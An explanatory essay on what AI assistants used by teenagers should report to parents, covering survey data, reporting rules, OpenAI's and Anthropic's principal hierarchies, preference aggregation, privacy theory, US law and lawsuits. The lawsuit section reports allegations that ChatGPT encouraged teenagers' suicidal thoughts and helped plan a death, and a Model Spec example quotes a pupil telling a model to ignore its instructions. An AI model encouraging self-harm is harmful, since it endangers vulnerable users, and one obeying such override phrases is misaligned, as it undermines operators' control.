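# AI Assistants for Teenagers: What Should Parents Be Told?

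## An assistant used by a teenager and overseen by a parent

An AI assistant, or chatbot, is a program that replies to messages in ordinary language. American children name ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, as their main AI tool more often than any other. Teenagers mostly use these programs on their own phones and computers, for homework, amusement, and questions they might otherwise ask a friend, a doctor or a parent. Some makers let a parent link an account to the teenager's, which gives the parent some control over the assistant and, depending on the product, some information about what the teenager does with it. People disagree about how much a parent should learn this way. Both the teenager's wish for privacy and the parent's wish to know have reasons behind them, and an assistant that gives one of them everything they ask for will sometimes fail the other.

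### What teenagers ask, and what parents know of it

Most American teenagers have tried a chatbot. The fullest recent count is *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates children's media and campaigns for online safety. As of March 2026, 71% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 77% of 16- and 17-year-olds had used a chatbot. Among 13- to 15-year-olds who used AI of any kind, 60% had turned to it for information or advice about their health or body, and 39% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. The survey counted the AI summaries at the top of search results as AI, so the 60% may include teenagers who read one after searching for a symptom, rather than confiding in a chatbot.

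Estimates of teenagers' emotional use of chatbots vary widely with the wording of the question. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 12% of teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a far higher figure from the JED Foundation, a mental health charity that surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17. Nearly two-thirds of them used chatbots for schoolwork and also used them as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. One boy told NPR that before a chemistry test he kept asking ChatGPT whether his grades would survive. He was stressed, but he might not have described this as seeking emotional support.

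Parents know about some of their teenagers' chatbot use. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *What parents say about their teen’s AI use*, surveyed 1,458 American teenagers and their parents in autumn 2025. While 64% of the teenagers said they used chatbots, 51% of the parents said their teenager did. Only 18% of parents said their teenager did not, and about three in ten were unsure, so much of the gap comes from parents' uncertainty. Just 18% of parents would be comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot.

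Young people tend not to mention those uses. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 and found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of that group, 63.3% had told nobody. Only 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician, according to *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults...* (2026), a report on the survey by the Houston television station KPRC. The sample includes legal adults, who may feel less need to tell a parent, so the figures for 15-year-olds could differ.

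Parents seem to notice the uses of AI that leave visible signs. Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026), in *What Parents Can See*, compared 1,628 posts about young people's AI companions from parents' and teenagers' forums on Reddit. Teenagers named emotional support as a benefit in 27% of their posts, and parents did so in 5% of theirs. Parents raised sexual content as a risk in 47% of their posts, and teenagers in 6%. Berkane and colleagues suggest that parents can notice hours of late-night chatting without reading the log, and that a sexual exchange stands out when they do read it, while venting about a fight with a friend looks like any other conversation. The percentages are rough, because only 139 of the posts came from parents and people who post about a problem are not typical. The explanation is still plausible, and it matters for deciding what to report to parents, because a parent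 who could read everything might still skim past an important conversation.

### Why both of them count

A principal is a person on whose behalf an assistant acts and whose instructions or interests it must weigh. The term comes from agency law, which governs people who act for others. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that under this law an agent owes the principal loyalty, and everyone else the agent deals with is a third party. An estate agent who sells a house, for example, works for the owner and has no such duty to the buyer. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) points out that developers of AI agents have mostly assumed the same simple arrangement, in which only one person is present and the agent serves that person. A teenager's account with a parent attached does not fit this arrangement.

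The teenager is a principal because they are the user. They type the requests, and good or bad advice will affect their health, friendships and standing at school. But a 15-year-old can want something that is bad for them, so an assistant that works on their behalf has to consider their interests as well as their instructions.

Parents have standing to oversee a teenager's use of an assistant because the law makes them responsible for the child's care, and they often set up the account or pay for it. Companies also rely on parents' responsibility. For example, OpenAI's privacy policy, in the copy kept by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, requires users under 18 to have permission from a parent or guardian.

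*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) describes a parent as a fiduciary to the child, someone with a duty to act in the child's best interests. The law currently puts no such duty on a chatbot. If the description is right, much of the parent's claim to information rests on needing it to look after the teenager, and the claim weakens where the information would not help. Parents still have some claim in those cases because they have interests of their own in what happens in their home, in their younger children and in whether household rules are followed.

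### What reaches the parent

A reporting rule sets what an assistant or its maker shares with the parent, and when. The most revealing rule is transcript access, which lets the parent read the conversations word for word. A topic summary shows the parent only the subjects discussed, such as "health" or "friendships". Meta's tools for parents work roughly like this. With danger alerts, the parent receives a message only when a conversation suggests serious harm. ChatGPT's linked accounts work this way. According to Consumer Reports, linking gives a parent no access to the conversation history unless something the child writes triggers a safety notification.

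Reports that the teenager chooses to send reveal even less. The assistant might offer to pass something on, or help to word it, but nothing leaves the conversation without the teenager's agreement. *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (2025) contains a similar proposal for homes where several AI agents serve different family members. A conversation with an AI therapist would stay as confidential as one with a human therapist, and the agents would need the user's explicit consent before sharing any of it. The least revealing option is no report at all, which leaves the parent to rely on what they see or hear for themselves.

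Real products don't fit neatly on a scale from giving parents transcripts to telling them nothing. A maker can combine a topic summary with danger alerts, and what triggers an alert matters a great deal. Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, showed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 a dozen simulated exchanges, including one in which a child asks about climbing onto the roof to see the stars better. Most of the parents wanted an immediate notification when their child asked about a sensitive or potentially concerning topic. That trigger covers much more than serious harm, and if it is broad enough, the alerts give parents much the same information as a topic summary, only sooner.

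It also matters what the teenager knows beforehand. Conditional confidentiality is a promise to keep what someone says private except in stated cases, such as danger to life. A teenager who is given this promise at the start knows that danger can trigger an alert. Without it, an alert can come as a complete surprise.

Controlling settings is separate from reporting, though both often appear on the same screen. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* describes quiet hours as a period when the linked teen account cannot use the program. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* also lists an option to remove the ability to make images. A parent who uses either setting learns nothing about any conversation. A family could combine strict settings with complete privacy, or give the parent full transcripts without setting any limits. If a parent objects to chatting at two in the morning, that is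 a good reason to set quiet hours, but not to read the chats.

### Words from the study of families

Researchers who study parents and adolescents already have terms for the ways parents learn about their teenagers' lives. Disclosure is when the teenager tells the parent things unprompted, such as who was at lunch or what went wrong with a friend. Solicitation is when the parent asks the teenager or the teenager's friends for information. Behavioural control means rules that require the teenager to get permission, or to say where they are going and with whom. Covert monitoring, or snooping, is looking through a teenager's messages, belongings or device without their knowledge.

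The distinctions matter because parents learn about their teenagers' lives mainly through disclosure, and an assistant's report may be a poor substitute for it. A report that the teenager decides to send is still disclosure. A topic summary is harder to classify because the teenager did not volunteer it and the parent did not ask for it, although a parent who reads "relationships" in the summary and then raises the subject is soliciting information. Transcript access works as a standing rule when everyone in the house knows about it, but the same software becomes covert monitoring if the teenager doesn't know the parent has access.

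### One 15-year-old and three conversations

Suppose a 15-year-old raises three matters with an assistant over a few weeks. The case is ordinary, because many teenagers that age ask AI about their bodies and feelings.

The teenager begins by asking how the contraceptive pill works and whether they would need a prescription. They can reasonably say that asking about the pill is not the same as having sex, that accurate information protects them either way, and that they should be able to find out a medical fact without a family discussion. The parent can reply that they are responsible for their child's health, that at 15 it matters who the partner is and how old, and that they want the chance to discuss sex in light of their own convictions. These concerns are real, but the question alone provides almost no information about them, and it could be for biology homework. The parent's case for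 a report is therefore fairly weak, but it would be much stronger if the teenager mentioned pressure or an adult partner.

A week later, the teenager asks the assistant about a party on Saturday. Older students are bringing alcohol, the parents believe the teenager will be at a friend's house, and the teenager wants to know how to avoid getting ill. The parent can point to a household rule, a particular night and something useful they could do, even if that is only to offer a lift home at midnight. The teenager can answer that they asked for advice to make the evening safer, and that a report would expose friends who never agreed to one. The parent's claim to be told is stronger than it was over contraception, mostly because they could act if they learned of the party by Saturday. It is stronger still if the teenager asks for help with the cover story, because the assistant would then be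 helping one principal deceive the other.

Then, late one night, the teenager writes that they have been having thoughts of self-harm. The parent can say that their child may be in danger and that somebody in the house can sit with them, make the room safer and get them to a doctor, which no program can do. That is hard to answer by appealing to privacy alone, and the teenager's wish for silence may conflict with their interest in staying safe. The teenager still has claims, but these are more about how someone is told than about whether anyone should know. Such thoughts range from fleeting to urgent, and the teenager might fairly ask for a warning before any message goes home, for a say in its wording, or for a different adult to receive it if the parent is part of the trouble.

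A family, or more often the assistant's maker, has to choose a reporting rule before any of these conversations happens, and the same rule then applies to all three.

| Reporting rule | Contraception | The party | Thoughts of self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript access | The question and the answer, if the parent reads that far | The plan, and any friends the teenager named | Everything the teenager wrote |
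| Topic summary | "Health", or "sexual health" if the categories are fine enough | Perhaps "social life", perhaps "alcohol" | "Mental health", possibly with no sign of how serious it is |
| Danger alert | Nothing | Nothing, unless the maker treats drinking at 15 as serious harm | An alert, if the software recognises the danger |
| Reports the teenager chooses to send | Whatever the teenager agrees to pass on | Whatever the teenager agrees to pass on | Whatever the teenager agrees to pass on, which may be nothing |
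| No report | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

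## How an assistant can answer to two people at once

The maker of a family's assistant has to decide what the assistant does when the teenager and the parent want different things. The maker can rank the two people, so that one person's instructions take priority. It can have the assistant learn what each of them wants and look for the action that best serves both. Or it can set rules for what information may be shared with whom, no matter who is asking. AI companies mostly rely on ranking.

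### Ranking whose instructions win

OpenAI publishes its ranking in the Model Spec, a document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company rewrote the document because models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgment in situations that their instructions do not address. The company regrouped its guidance around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the order of authority "fundamentally unchanged".

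The October 2025 version of the Spec sets out that order in full (OpenAI, 2025). Root rules come first. They appear only in the Spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules come second. OpenAI can vary them by product or by the user's age, but developers and users cannot change them. Instructions from developers, the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models, come third, and instructions from the user come fourth. Guidelines come last, and are defaults that a hint from the context can override. When two instructions conflict, the model follows the higher one, or the later one if both have the same rank.

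In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has told the model to act as a maths tutor and give hints instead of answers. A pupil then tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints, because the developer's instructions take priority over the pupil's.

Parents have no level of their own. If the 15-year-old's mother types into the chat on the teenager's phone that the assistant must never discuss alcohol, the model receives this as a message from the user. If the teenager then types the opposite, that message has the same level and takes precedence because it came later. If the teenager pastes in a text message from the mother, the model treats her words as quoted material, which has no authority by default.

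A parent's wishes therefore need the backing of someone with more authority, which on a linked ChatGPT account is OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), parents can now set quiet hours, content settings, and study hours, when a step-by-step tutoring mode is on by default. A parent who changes a content setting chooses among options OpenAI has approved, and the choice presumably reaches the model with OpenAI's authority and takes priority over anything the teenager types. Quiet hours need not involve the model, since the app can lock itself. Another company could build a family assistant on OpenAI's models and write a parent's own rules into its developer instructions, much as the tutoring firm did.

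OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025) adds four commitments for users aged 13 to 17: to put their safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, to encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, to avoid both condescending to teenagers and treating them as adults, and to set clear expectations. The model should take extra care with risky topics, including self-harm, dangerous activities and substances, and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. Fox News reported that the model should also avoid advice that helps teenagers hide risky behaviour from caregivers, even if the teenager presents the request as fiction. This rule does not require the model to tell parents anything.

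The ranking makes it fairly clear how the model should handle the conversation about Saturday's party. The teenager wants to know how to avoid getting ill from alcohol, so the model should put safety first. It could explain the signs of alcohol poisoning, point out that not drinking is safest, and suggest an adult who could pick the teenager up. If the teenager asks for a convincing story about staying at a friend's house, the model should decline.

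None of this informs the parent. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI barred the model from acting as an enforcer of laws or morality, and gave whistleblowing as an example. It also barred the model from contacting another person unprompted to solve a user's problem. In a related warning quoted by Mowshowitz, the 2026 text says the model should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". Even if the model predicts that by Sunday the teenager will be glad somebody told their mother, it can only suggest asking for a lift and leave the choice to the teenager.

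What the parent learns depends on the software around the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec describes the model and not the entire product, which also includes monitoring and policy enforcement. The Spec's order of authority therefore largely doesn't cover the rule for what a linked account reports to a parent, although families are most likely to argue about that rule. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) notes OpenAI's admission that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so the assistant may not always apply the order even within the conversation.

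Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes between giving Claude instructions and having interests that Claude should consider. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 uses the term "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should weigh: Anthropic itself, operators (the businesses that build on Claude) and users. Claude should trust them in roughly that order, but the order is not strict. For example, an operator can restrict what Claude does for users but cannot turn Claude against their basic interests. Everyone else is a non-principal. Claude should be honest and considerate towards non-principals and care about their interests, but it should not take orders from them.

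A parent who is not in the conversation belongs to this last group. The parent's worry is a reason for Claude to suggest a lift home, but the parent cannot instruct Claude unless the operator arranges it, which Anthropic allows. An operator can tell Claude that different users have authority over different matters, as in an office where one person is in charge of the design and another of the budget. A family product could let the parent set hours and spending and let the teenager decide what is shared outside a conversation. Anthropic restricted its own Claude app to adults when it published the constitution, so where teenagers were concerned it was thinking more of operators' products than of its own.

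Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. A model that relies on judgment can distinguish a party with a sober driver from one at a stranger's house, but a teenager will find it harder to predict what the model will do. The difference is one of degree, because OpenAI also tells its models to consider what third parties would probably want when interpreting instructions.

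### Weighing what each person wants

A strict ranking ignores how much each person cares. If the teenager ranks higher, the teenager wins even when they barely mind and the parent is frantic. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a machine that instead tries to learn several people's preferences and combine them.

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person without knowing at the start what that person wants. The version with several principals, the people being helped, has N people and one machine. At each step they all act, and the state of the world changes. Person i receives a reward R(s, a; θᵢ), which depends on the state s, the actions a, and that person's preferences θᵢ. Each person knows their own θᵢ, but the machine starts with only a probability for each possible value and revises these probabilities as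 it observes what people do. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward for all N people.

Suppose the assistant has three options on the Friday before the party. The scores below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Option | Teenager's score | Parent's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Ask the parent for a lift home at midnight | 6 | 7 | 13 |
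| Report everything, with names and the address | 0 | 9 | 9 |

With honest scores, the assistant asks for the lift. But the teenager can do better by exaggerating. If they claim that silence is worth 10 and the lift only 2, the totals become 10 for silence, 9 for the lift and 9 for the full report, so the assistant says nothing. The teenager gets an outcome truly worth 9 to them instead of 6. The parent has the same incentive. If the teenager is honest but the parent claims 2 for the lift and 10 for the full report, the totals become 9, 8 and 10, and the parent gets the report.

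If both exaggerate, silence and the full report tie at 10, and the lift drops to 4. A coin toss between the tied options gives each person an average of 4.5 by their true scores, which is less than they would have got by telling the truth.

A different way of counting would not remove the problem. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that any decision procedure that doesn't involve chance has at least one of three defects: one person can dictate the result, only two results are possible, or somebody can sometimes gain by acting strategically. Fickinger and colleagues found a way to avoid this problem under special conditions. In their game, people first do some work of their own, which earns them something and also shows the machine what they value. If they earn a large enough share of the total this way, they would lose more than they gained by misrepresenting what they value, so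 they behave honestly.

Teenagers usually lose nothing by exaggerating to a chatbot, for example by typing that a lift from their mother would be humiliating. Their behaviour may be better evidence of what they want. A teenager who asks twice how they will get home would probably value a lift. But if a parent turned up because of those questions, the teenager might stop asking them.

Even if everyone is honest, someone must decide how much weight to give each person's preferences. Let w be the parent's weight and 1 − w the teenager's. With the true scores in the table, the assistant says nothing when w is below 0.3, asks for the lift when w is between 0.3 and 0.75, and reports everything when w is above 0.75. Learning more about their preferences will not reveal the right value of w.

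The scores do not have a common unit. Doubling all the teenager's scores would not change any of the teenager's choices, but it would affect the total exactly as doubling the teenager's weight would. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, if a group's choices are consistent and respect unanimous preferences in a certain technical sense, they must maximise a weighted sum of its members' scores. His proof does not determine the weights. One could argue for a high w because the parent is legally responsible, for a low w because the teenager has to live with the result at school, or for a w that falls steadily as the teenager ages from 13 to 17. Whoever programs the assistant has to make a moral choice about the weights, even if they choose equal ones.

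Parent and teenager may also disagree about the facts. The parent may think that somebody will probably get hurt on Saturday, while the teenager thinks it very unlikely. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) shows that when two people have different beliefs, the most efficient bargain between them gives more weight over time to the one whose predictions turn out better. Many families do something similar when they give a later curfew to a teenager who keeps coming home safely. The rule is less attractive for an assistant, since a parent who feared a rare but terrible accident would lose influence with every weekend that passed without one.

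### Rules for where information may go

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers a test that does not require adding up anyone's preferences. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and her later book *Privacy in Context* (2010) argue that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and that a disclosure violates privacy when it breaks those norms. For example, a patient expects a doctor to show an X-ray to a specialist but not to the patient's employer, a difference that the labels "private" and "shared" don't capture.

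Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence or because the law requires it. Changing any one of these can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. A new practice that breaks settled norms is presumed unacceptable, but the next step is to ask whether it might still be better, given people's interests, their freedom and the purposes of the setting. Without that step, the theory would protect even bad customs.

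In the party example, the teenager has sent the assistant a health question, a plan for Saturday and the fact that older students are bringing alcohol. A report would pass all of this on to the parent. Disclosing the part about the older students is especially hard to justify, because they never spoke to the assistant and the parent may ring their families. A message asking for a lift would reveal much less and could leave the other students out.

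A chatbot conversation is harder to match to a familiar setting. If it is like talking to a friend, telling a parent would be a betrayal. A school nurse might answer the question about alcohol and keep it confidential unless the danger seemed serious. Most parents would expect a babysitter to tell them about the party. A teenager who typed the question into a search engine would not expect anyone at home to hear about it. Teenagers use the same program for schoolwork, companionship and medical questions, sometimes in one evening, and families have had only a few years to form habits around it. The theory works best where norms are settled, which is a serious weakness here.

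An assistant's maker can reduce the uncertainty by stating the terms before a conversation starts, as conditional confidentiality does. But Nissenbaum has criticised the idea that a notice and a click make any use of information acceptable, and a 15-year-old who must accept transcript access or go without the assistant has little choice. The terms still have to suit what people use the conversation for, which is an argument for reporting rules that differ by subject. A parent could then see how homework was going without reading questions about contraception.

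OpenAI's rules for its models already include something like this test. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI tells the model to treat a user's private content as confidential by default. Before sending sensitive information through another program, the model should consider how sensitive it is, whether the recipient is trustworthy, and whether the user agreed to share it. The October 2026 version adds several pages on using context and past conversations, which, according to Mowshowitz's summary, include a warning against giving away private information. On a shared family tablet, this would mean that the assistant doesn't bring up the teenager's question about the pill while a parent is planning a holiday.

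### Honest answers to both of them

Suppose that before mentioning the party, the teenager asks, "Will you tell my mum?" A simple "no" might keep the teenager talking, but it could be false on a linked account, because the company may send an alert. "Yes" would usually be false too. ChatGPT could truthfully answer that it won't message her itself, but that if the accounts are linked, OpenAI may notify her when the company detects signs of serious danger. The assistant can't promise that she will never find out, since she might pick up an unlocked phone.

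The assistant may not be able to tell whether a parent is linked to the account. OpenAI acknowledges that a model rarely has information about the safeguards outside it. When the assistant can't tell, it should say so and tell the teenager where to check the settings. It would be better for the developer to give the model the facts about the account. OpenAI has a reason to do this, since it has committed to setting clear expectations for teenagers.

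The answer is most useful before the teenager has revealed anything, because they can still decide what to share. If they ask after describing thoughts of self-harm, an alert may already be on its way, so it would be misleading for the assistant to call one a remote possibility.

Parents' settings can cause a similar problem. A setting might make the assistant avoid the subject of alcohol, leaving the teenager to wonder why its answers are so thin. OpenAI tells the model not to apply higher-ranking instructions quietly if that would mislead the user, but it makes an exception for instructions explicitly marked as confidential. If a family product used that exception to hide a parent's rule, the teenager could mistake a restricted answer for a complete one.

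Suppose the mother asks, "Is anything wrong?" If she asks through her own ChatGPT account, the assistant can truthfully answer that it has no access to the teenager's conversations. Family agents designed with separate memories could give her the same answer. A household assistant that serves both people and remembers the party is in a harder position. It would deceive her if it said everything was fine, and expose the teenager if it told her about the party. It could decline to answer, but whether that protects the teenager depends on how it answers the same question on other days.

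Suppose something is wrong on one day in ten. If the assistant replies "everything is fine" on all the good days and declines to answer on the bad ones, the mother knows that a refusal means trouble. If it also declines on one in ten of the good days, a refusal still raises the chance of trouble from 10% to about 53%. In general, if p is the chance that something is wrong and q is the share of good days on which the assistant declines, the chance of trouble after a refusal is p / (p + q(1 − p)). She learns nothing from a refusal only if q is 1, meaning the assistant declines every time.

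American government agencies face the same problem when someone asks for records whose existence is secret. They reply that they can neither confirm nor deny that the records exist. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after a ship involved in a secret CIA operation. The reply protects the secret only if agencies also use it when there are no records. OpenAI has a similar rule that when a model refuses someone who is probing for confidential information, it should not confirm or deny anything about that information.

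A household assistant could always tell the mother that it does not discuss the teenager's conversations, whether or not there is anything to report, and that she would do better to ask the teenager. This answer is honest and keeps the conversations private, but it means the assistant can never reassure her when all is well. If the assistant could reassure her with the teenager's approval, she would learn to worry whenever no reassurance came. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed this effect in 1981 for sellers who can prove the quality of their goods. Buyers assume the worst about a seller who offers no proof, so even sellers of mediocre goods feel pressure to reveal the quality.

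When an assistant sends danger alerts, a parent who receives none has some reason to feel reassured. How much reassurance is justified depends on how often the software recognises danger. Suppose 5% of a group of teenagers are in serious danger and there are no false alarms. If the software catches 80% of those cases, a teenager whose parent has received no alert has about a 1% chance of being in danger. If it catches only 30%, the chance is about 3.6%. An honest answer to a parent should therefore warn that the alerts can miss things.

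## The view that parents should see what their teenager discusses

Some people think parents should be able to look at their teenager's conversations themselves, because danger alerts can miss things. They want parents to know roughly what the teenager talks about, to hear quickly when something seems wrong, and to be able to read the conversation if they have reason to. Few of them want parents to read every message as it arrives.

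### Why a parent might want to look

The first argument for this view is that parents know things about their teenager that an assistant doesn't. A parent may remember that their son stopped eating after his grandfather died, or that their daughter makes grim jokes when she is bored, and can read the same sentence very differently depending on which of them wrote it. An assistant has only the conversation and perhaps some notes from earlier ones, so it can't see a dinner left uneaten or notice that a friend has stopped coming round.

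Parents can also act on what they learn. An assistant can recommend ringing the school or locking away the medicines, but a parent usually has to do these things for a 15-year-old.

Even parents who trust their teenager may have reason to read the conversations. Parents usually get to meet a new friend, tutor or coach and form an opinion of them, but they can judge a chatbot's advice to their child only by reading some of it. Trouble can also build up slowly, without any single message alarming enough to trigger an alert. A parent who read a month of conversations might notice that the chatbot had become the teenager's main confidant.

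Some professional advice also supports this view. In a statement that OpenAI published with its rules for teenage users, Arthur Evans, the chief executive of the American Psychological Association, wrote that young people's experiences with AI should be "thoroughly supervised and discussed with trusted adults". Evans did not say that supervision has to include reading the chats, and a family could follow much of his advice by talking about those experiences. The argument for letting parents see the chats also assumes that the parent is not the cause of the teenager's problems.

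### What American law lets a parent see

American law mostly favours the parent. *Regulating Social Media Through Family Law* (Silbaugh and Caplan-Bricker, 2025) argues that minors have privacy from the state and from companies, but generally not from their parents. Parents control access to a child's school records until the child turns 18. They can take the child's mail and read the child's diary. They can generally see medical records too, although federal rules make exceptions for some care that minors can consent to on their own.

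Parents have similar authority over what a child reads and whom the child meets. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes summaries of American law, recognises that minors have a right to receive information, but this right restricts the government, so parents can still limit what their own child watches or looks up online. They can also decide whether a neighbour, a coach or a company has any contact with the child. By this reasoning, a company that refused to show parents a 15-year-old's chats would give the teenager more privacy from their parents than a diary does.

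Silbaugh and Caplan-Bricker argue that parents are better placed than judges, officials or companies to decide when circumstances justify intruding on a teenager's privacy, because families differ in their values and children differ in their needs. They assume that most parents usually respect that privacy, and they think common sense favours doing so. They add that parents get the blame if they decide wrongly. When a teenager dies by suicide or attacks somebody, people ask why the parents hadn't been watching.

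This is a good argument against forbidding parents to look, but a much weaker one for saying that they should, because a parent can have a legal power and be unwise to use it. It also doesn't show that companies must build tools for this, just as a parent's right to read a diary doesn't require the firm that sold it to send them a copy.

States have had trouble turning parents' authority into duties for technology companies. In 2023 and 2024, several passed laws that required a parent's consent before a minor could join a social network. Some also let parents delete the account or see the data. When Silbaugh and Caplan-Bricker wrote, federal courts had suspended laws to protect minors online in Arkansas, California, Texas, Ohio, Utah and Mississippi, on the ground that they violated the First Amendment's protection of speech. The judge in the Ohio case called the consent requirement "a breathtakingly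 blunt instrument". Silbaugh and Caplan-Bricker reply that a state that helps parents make their own choices is not choosing which speech children may hear. They compare the consent laws with the rules on tattoos. Courts treat tattoos as protected expression, but minors can get one only with a parent's consent, if at all.

Laws that apply to chatbots vary in how much they offer parents. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, and lets the parent review what they collected, but it does not cover teenagers. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, companies must also remind users they know are minors that they are talking to a program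 and should take a break. As enacted, the law does not require companies to notify parents or give them any tools.

Two bills in Congress went further. The CHAT Act, which Senator Jon Husted introduced in September 2025, would require companies to link a minor's companion chatbot account to a parent's, get the parent's consent, and tell the parent immediately about any interaction involving suicidal thoughts. It would not give parents the transcripts. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a month later, would instead ban AI companions for minors.

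### Adam Raine and his parents' suit

People arguing for this view most often cite the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matt and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their account appears in Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from an organisation that represents the family.

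Adam started using ChatGPT for help with homework. His parents allege that over several months it became his confidant and encouraged even his most negative thoughts. They say he discussed suicide with it for weeks and that it helped him plan his death. They blame the design of GPT-4o, the model he was using, and allege that OpenAI rushed its release despite clear safety problems. "We want to save lives by educating parents and families", Matt Raine said when they filed the suit.

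Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists the legal claims as wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Under strict liability, a manufacturer can be responsible for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. On the day the family sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, such as easier access to emergency services. In a court filing that November, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

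The family's allegations remain unproved. The Raines' suit is one of several against OpenAI that a judge considered for joint handling after a hearing on 30 January 2026 (Superior Court of California, 2026). According to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, the cases are now going forward together in San Francisco because they raise common questions of law and fact. This procedural decision does not settle what ChatGPT did or whether it caused anyone's death.

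The litigation has grown since then. In July, Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported about two dozen suits, said the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, and noted that the litigation could last for years. By 1 December there were 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would put it outside strict product liability. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026), the families are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

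Eight state attorneys general also announced suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, and the suits pay particular attention to claims made to parents. If the states can prove this, it would help to explain why some parents saw no need to check what their teenagers discussed.

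Adam died months before OpenAI introduced parental controls, so his parents had no linked account to consult. His case strongly supports telling parents something, but it less clearly supports showing them everything, because danger alerts are meant to catch weeks of conversation about suicide. With a working alert, his parents would not have needed the transcripts to know that he was in danger.

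Another of the San Francisco suits is a better argument for transcripts. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. He had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith, and his father told reporters that the family had felt he was "totally safe". According to The San Francisco Focal, the suit alleges that the conversations changed after Mathias mentioned a book about the Roman emperor and philosopher Marcus Aurelius, and that ChatGPT acted as a mentor and introduced dark ideas about existence unprompted. Many parents would be pleased to see "philosophy" in a topic summary. According to the suit, he began to express suicidal thoughts in late March. An alert could have reached his family then, but if the suit's account is accurate, a parent reading the conversations might have noticed the change earlier.

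### What 24 parents wanted to know

The lawsuits concern the worst outcomes. Driscoll and colleagues chose less extreme conversations for their interviews with 24 parents. They had a small OpenAI model write exchanges between invented children and a chatbot, then removed near-duplicates until they had 66. Four parents rated how realistic and how concerning each one was, and the researchers kept 12 that seemed realistic and had divided the four parents.

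The 24 parents in the main study each had 45 minutes to review as many of the 12 as they could. For each exchange that worried them, they explained why, how they would change the chatbot's reply, and whether and how they would want to hear about it.

The researchers describe the exchanges as seemingly benign. That seems right for a child who writes "I love you" to the chatbot or wants to get only perfect scores, but it hardly fits a child who asks how to start a small fire in their room without getting caught, even though the chatbot refuses to help. Examples like this probably made parents want alerts more than a typical week of their child's chats would.

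The child's questions often worried parents more than the chatbot's replies. Twenty of the 24 parents thought that at least one of the questions could be a sign of harmful intentions. Thirteen worried that the chatbot had missed what the child meant, for instance when it refused to explain how to open a door without a key and had not asked why the child wanted to know. Five feared that children would depend on the chatbot, and five doubted that its safeguards would still work if a child kept rephrasing a question.

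Most of the changes parents wanted were to the conversation itself, and a chatbot could make these without reporting anything to the parents. Nineteen wanted the chatbot to correct the child's understanding, usually by explaining the risks or what was wrong with the request. Seventeen wanted it to ask what the child meant or give more emotional support, and 14 wanted it to refuse or leave something out. Ten wanted it to direct the child to a parent or to the family's own guidance.

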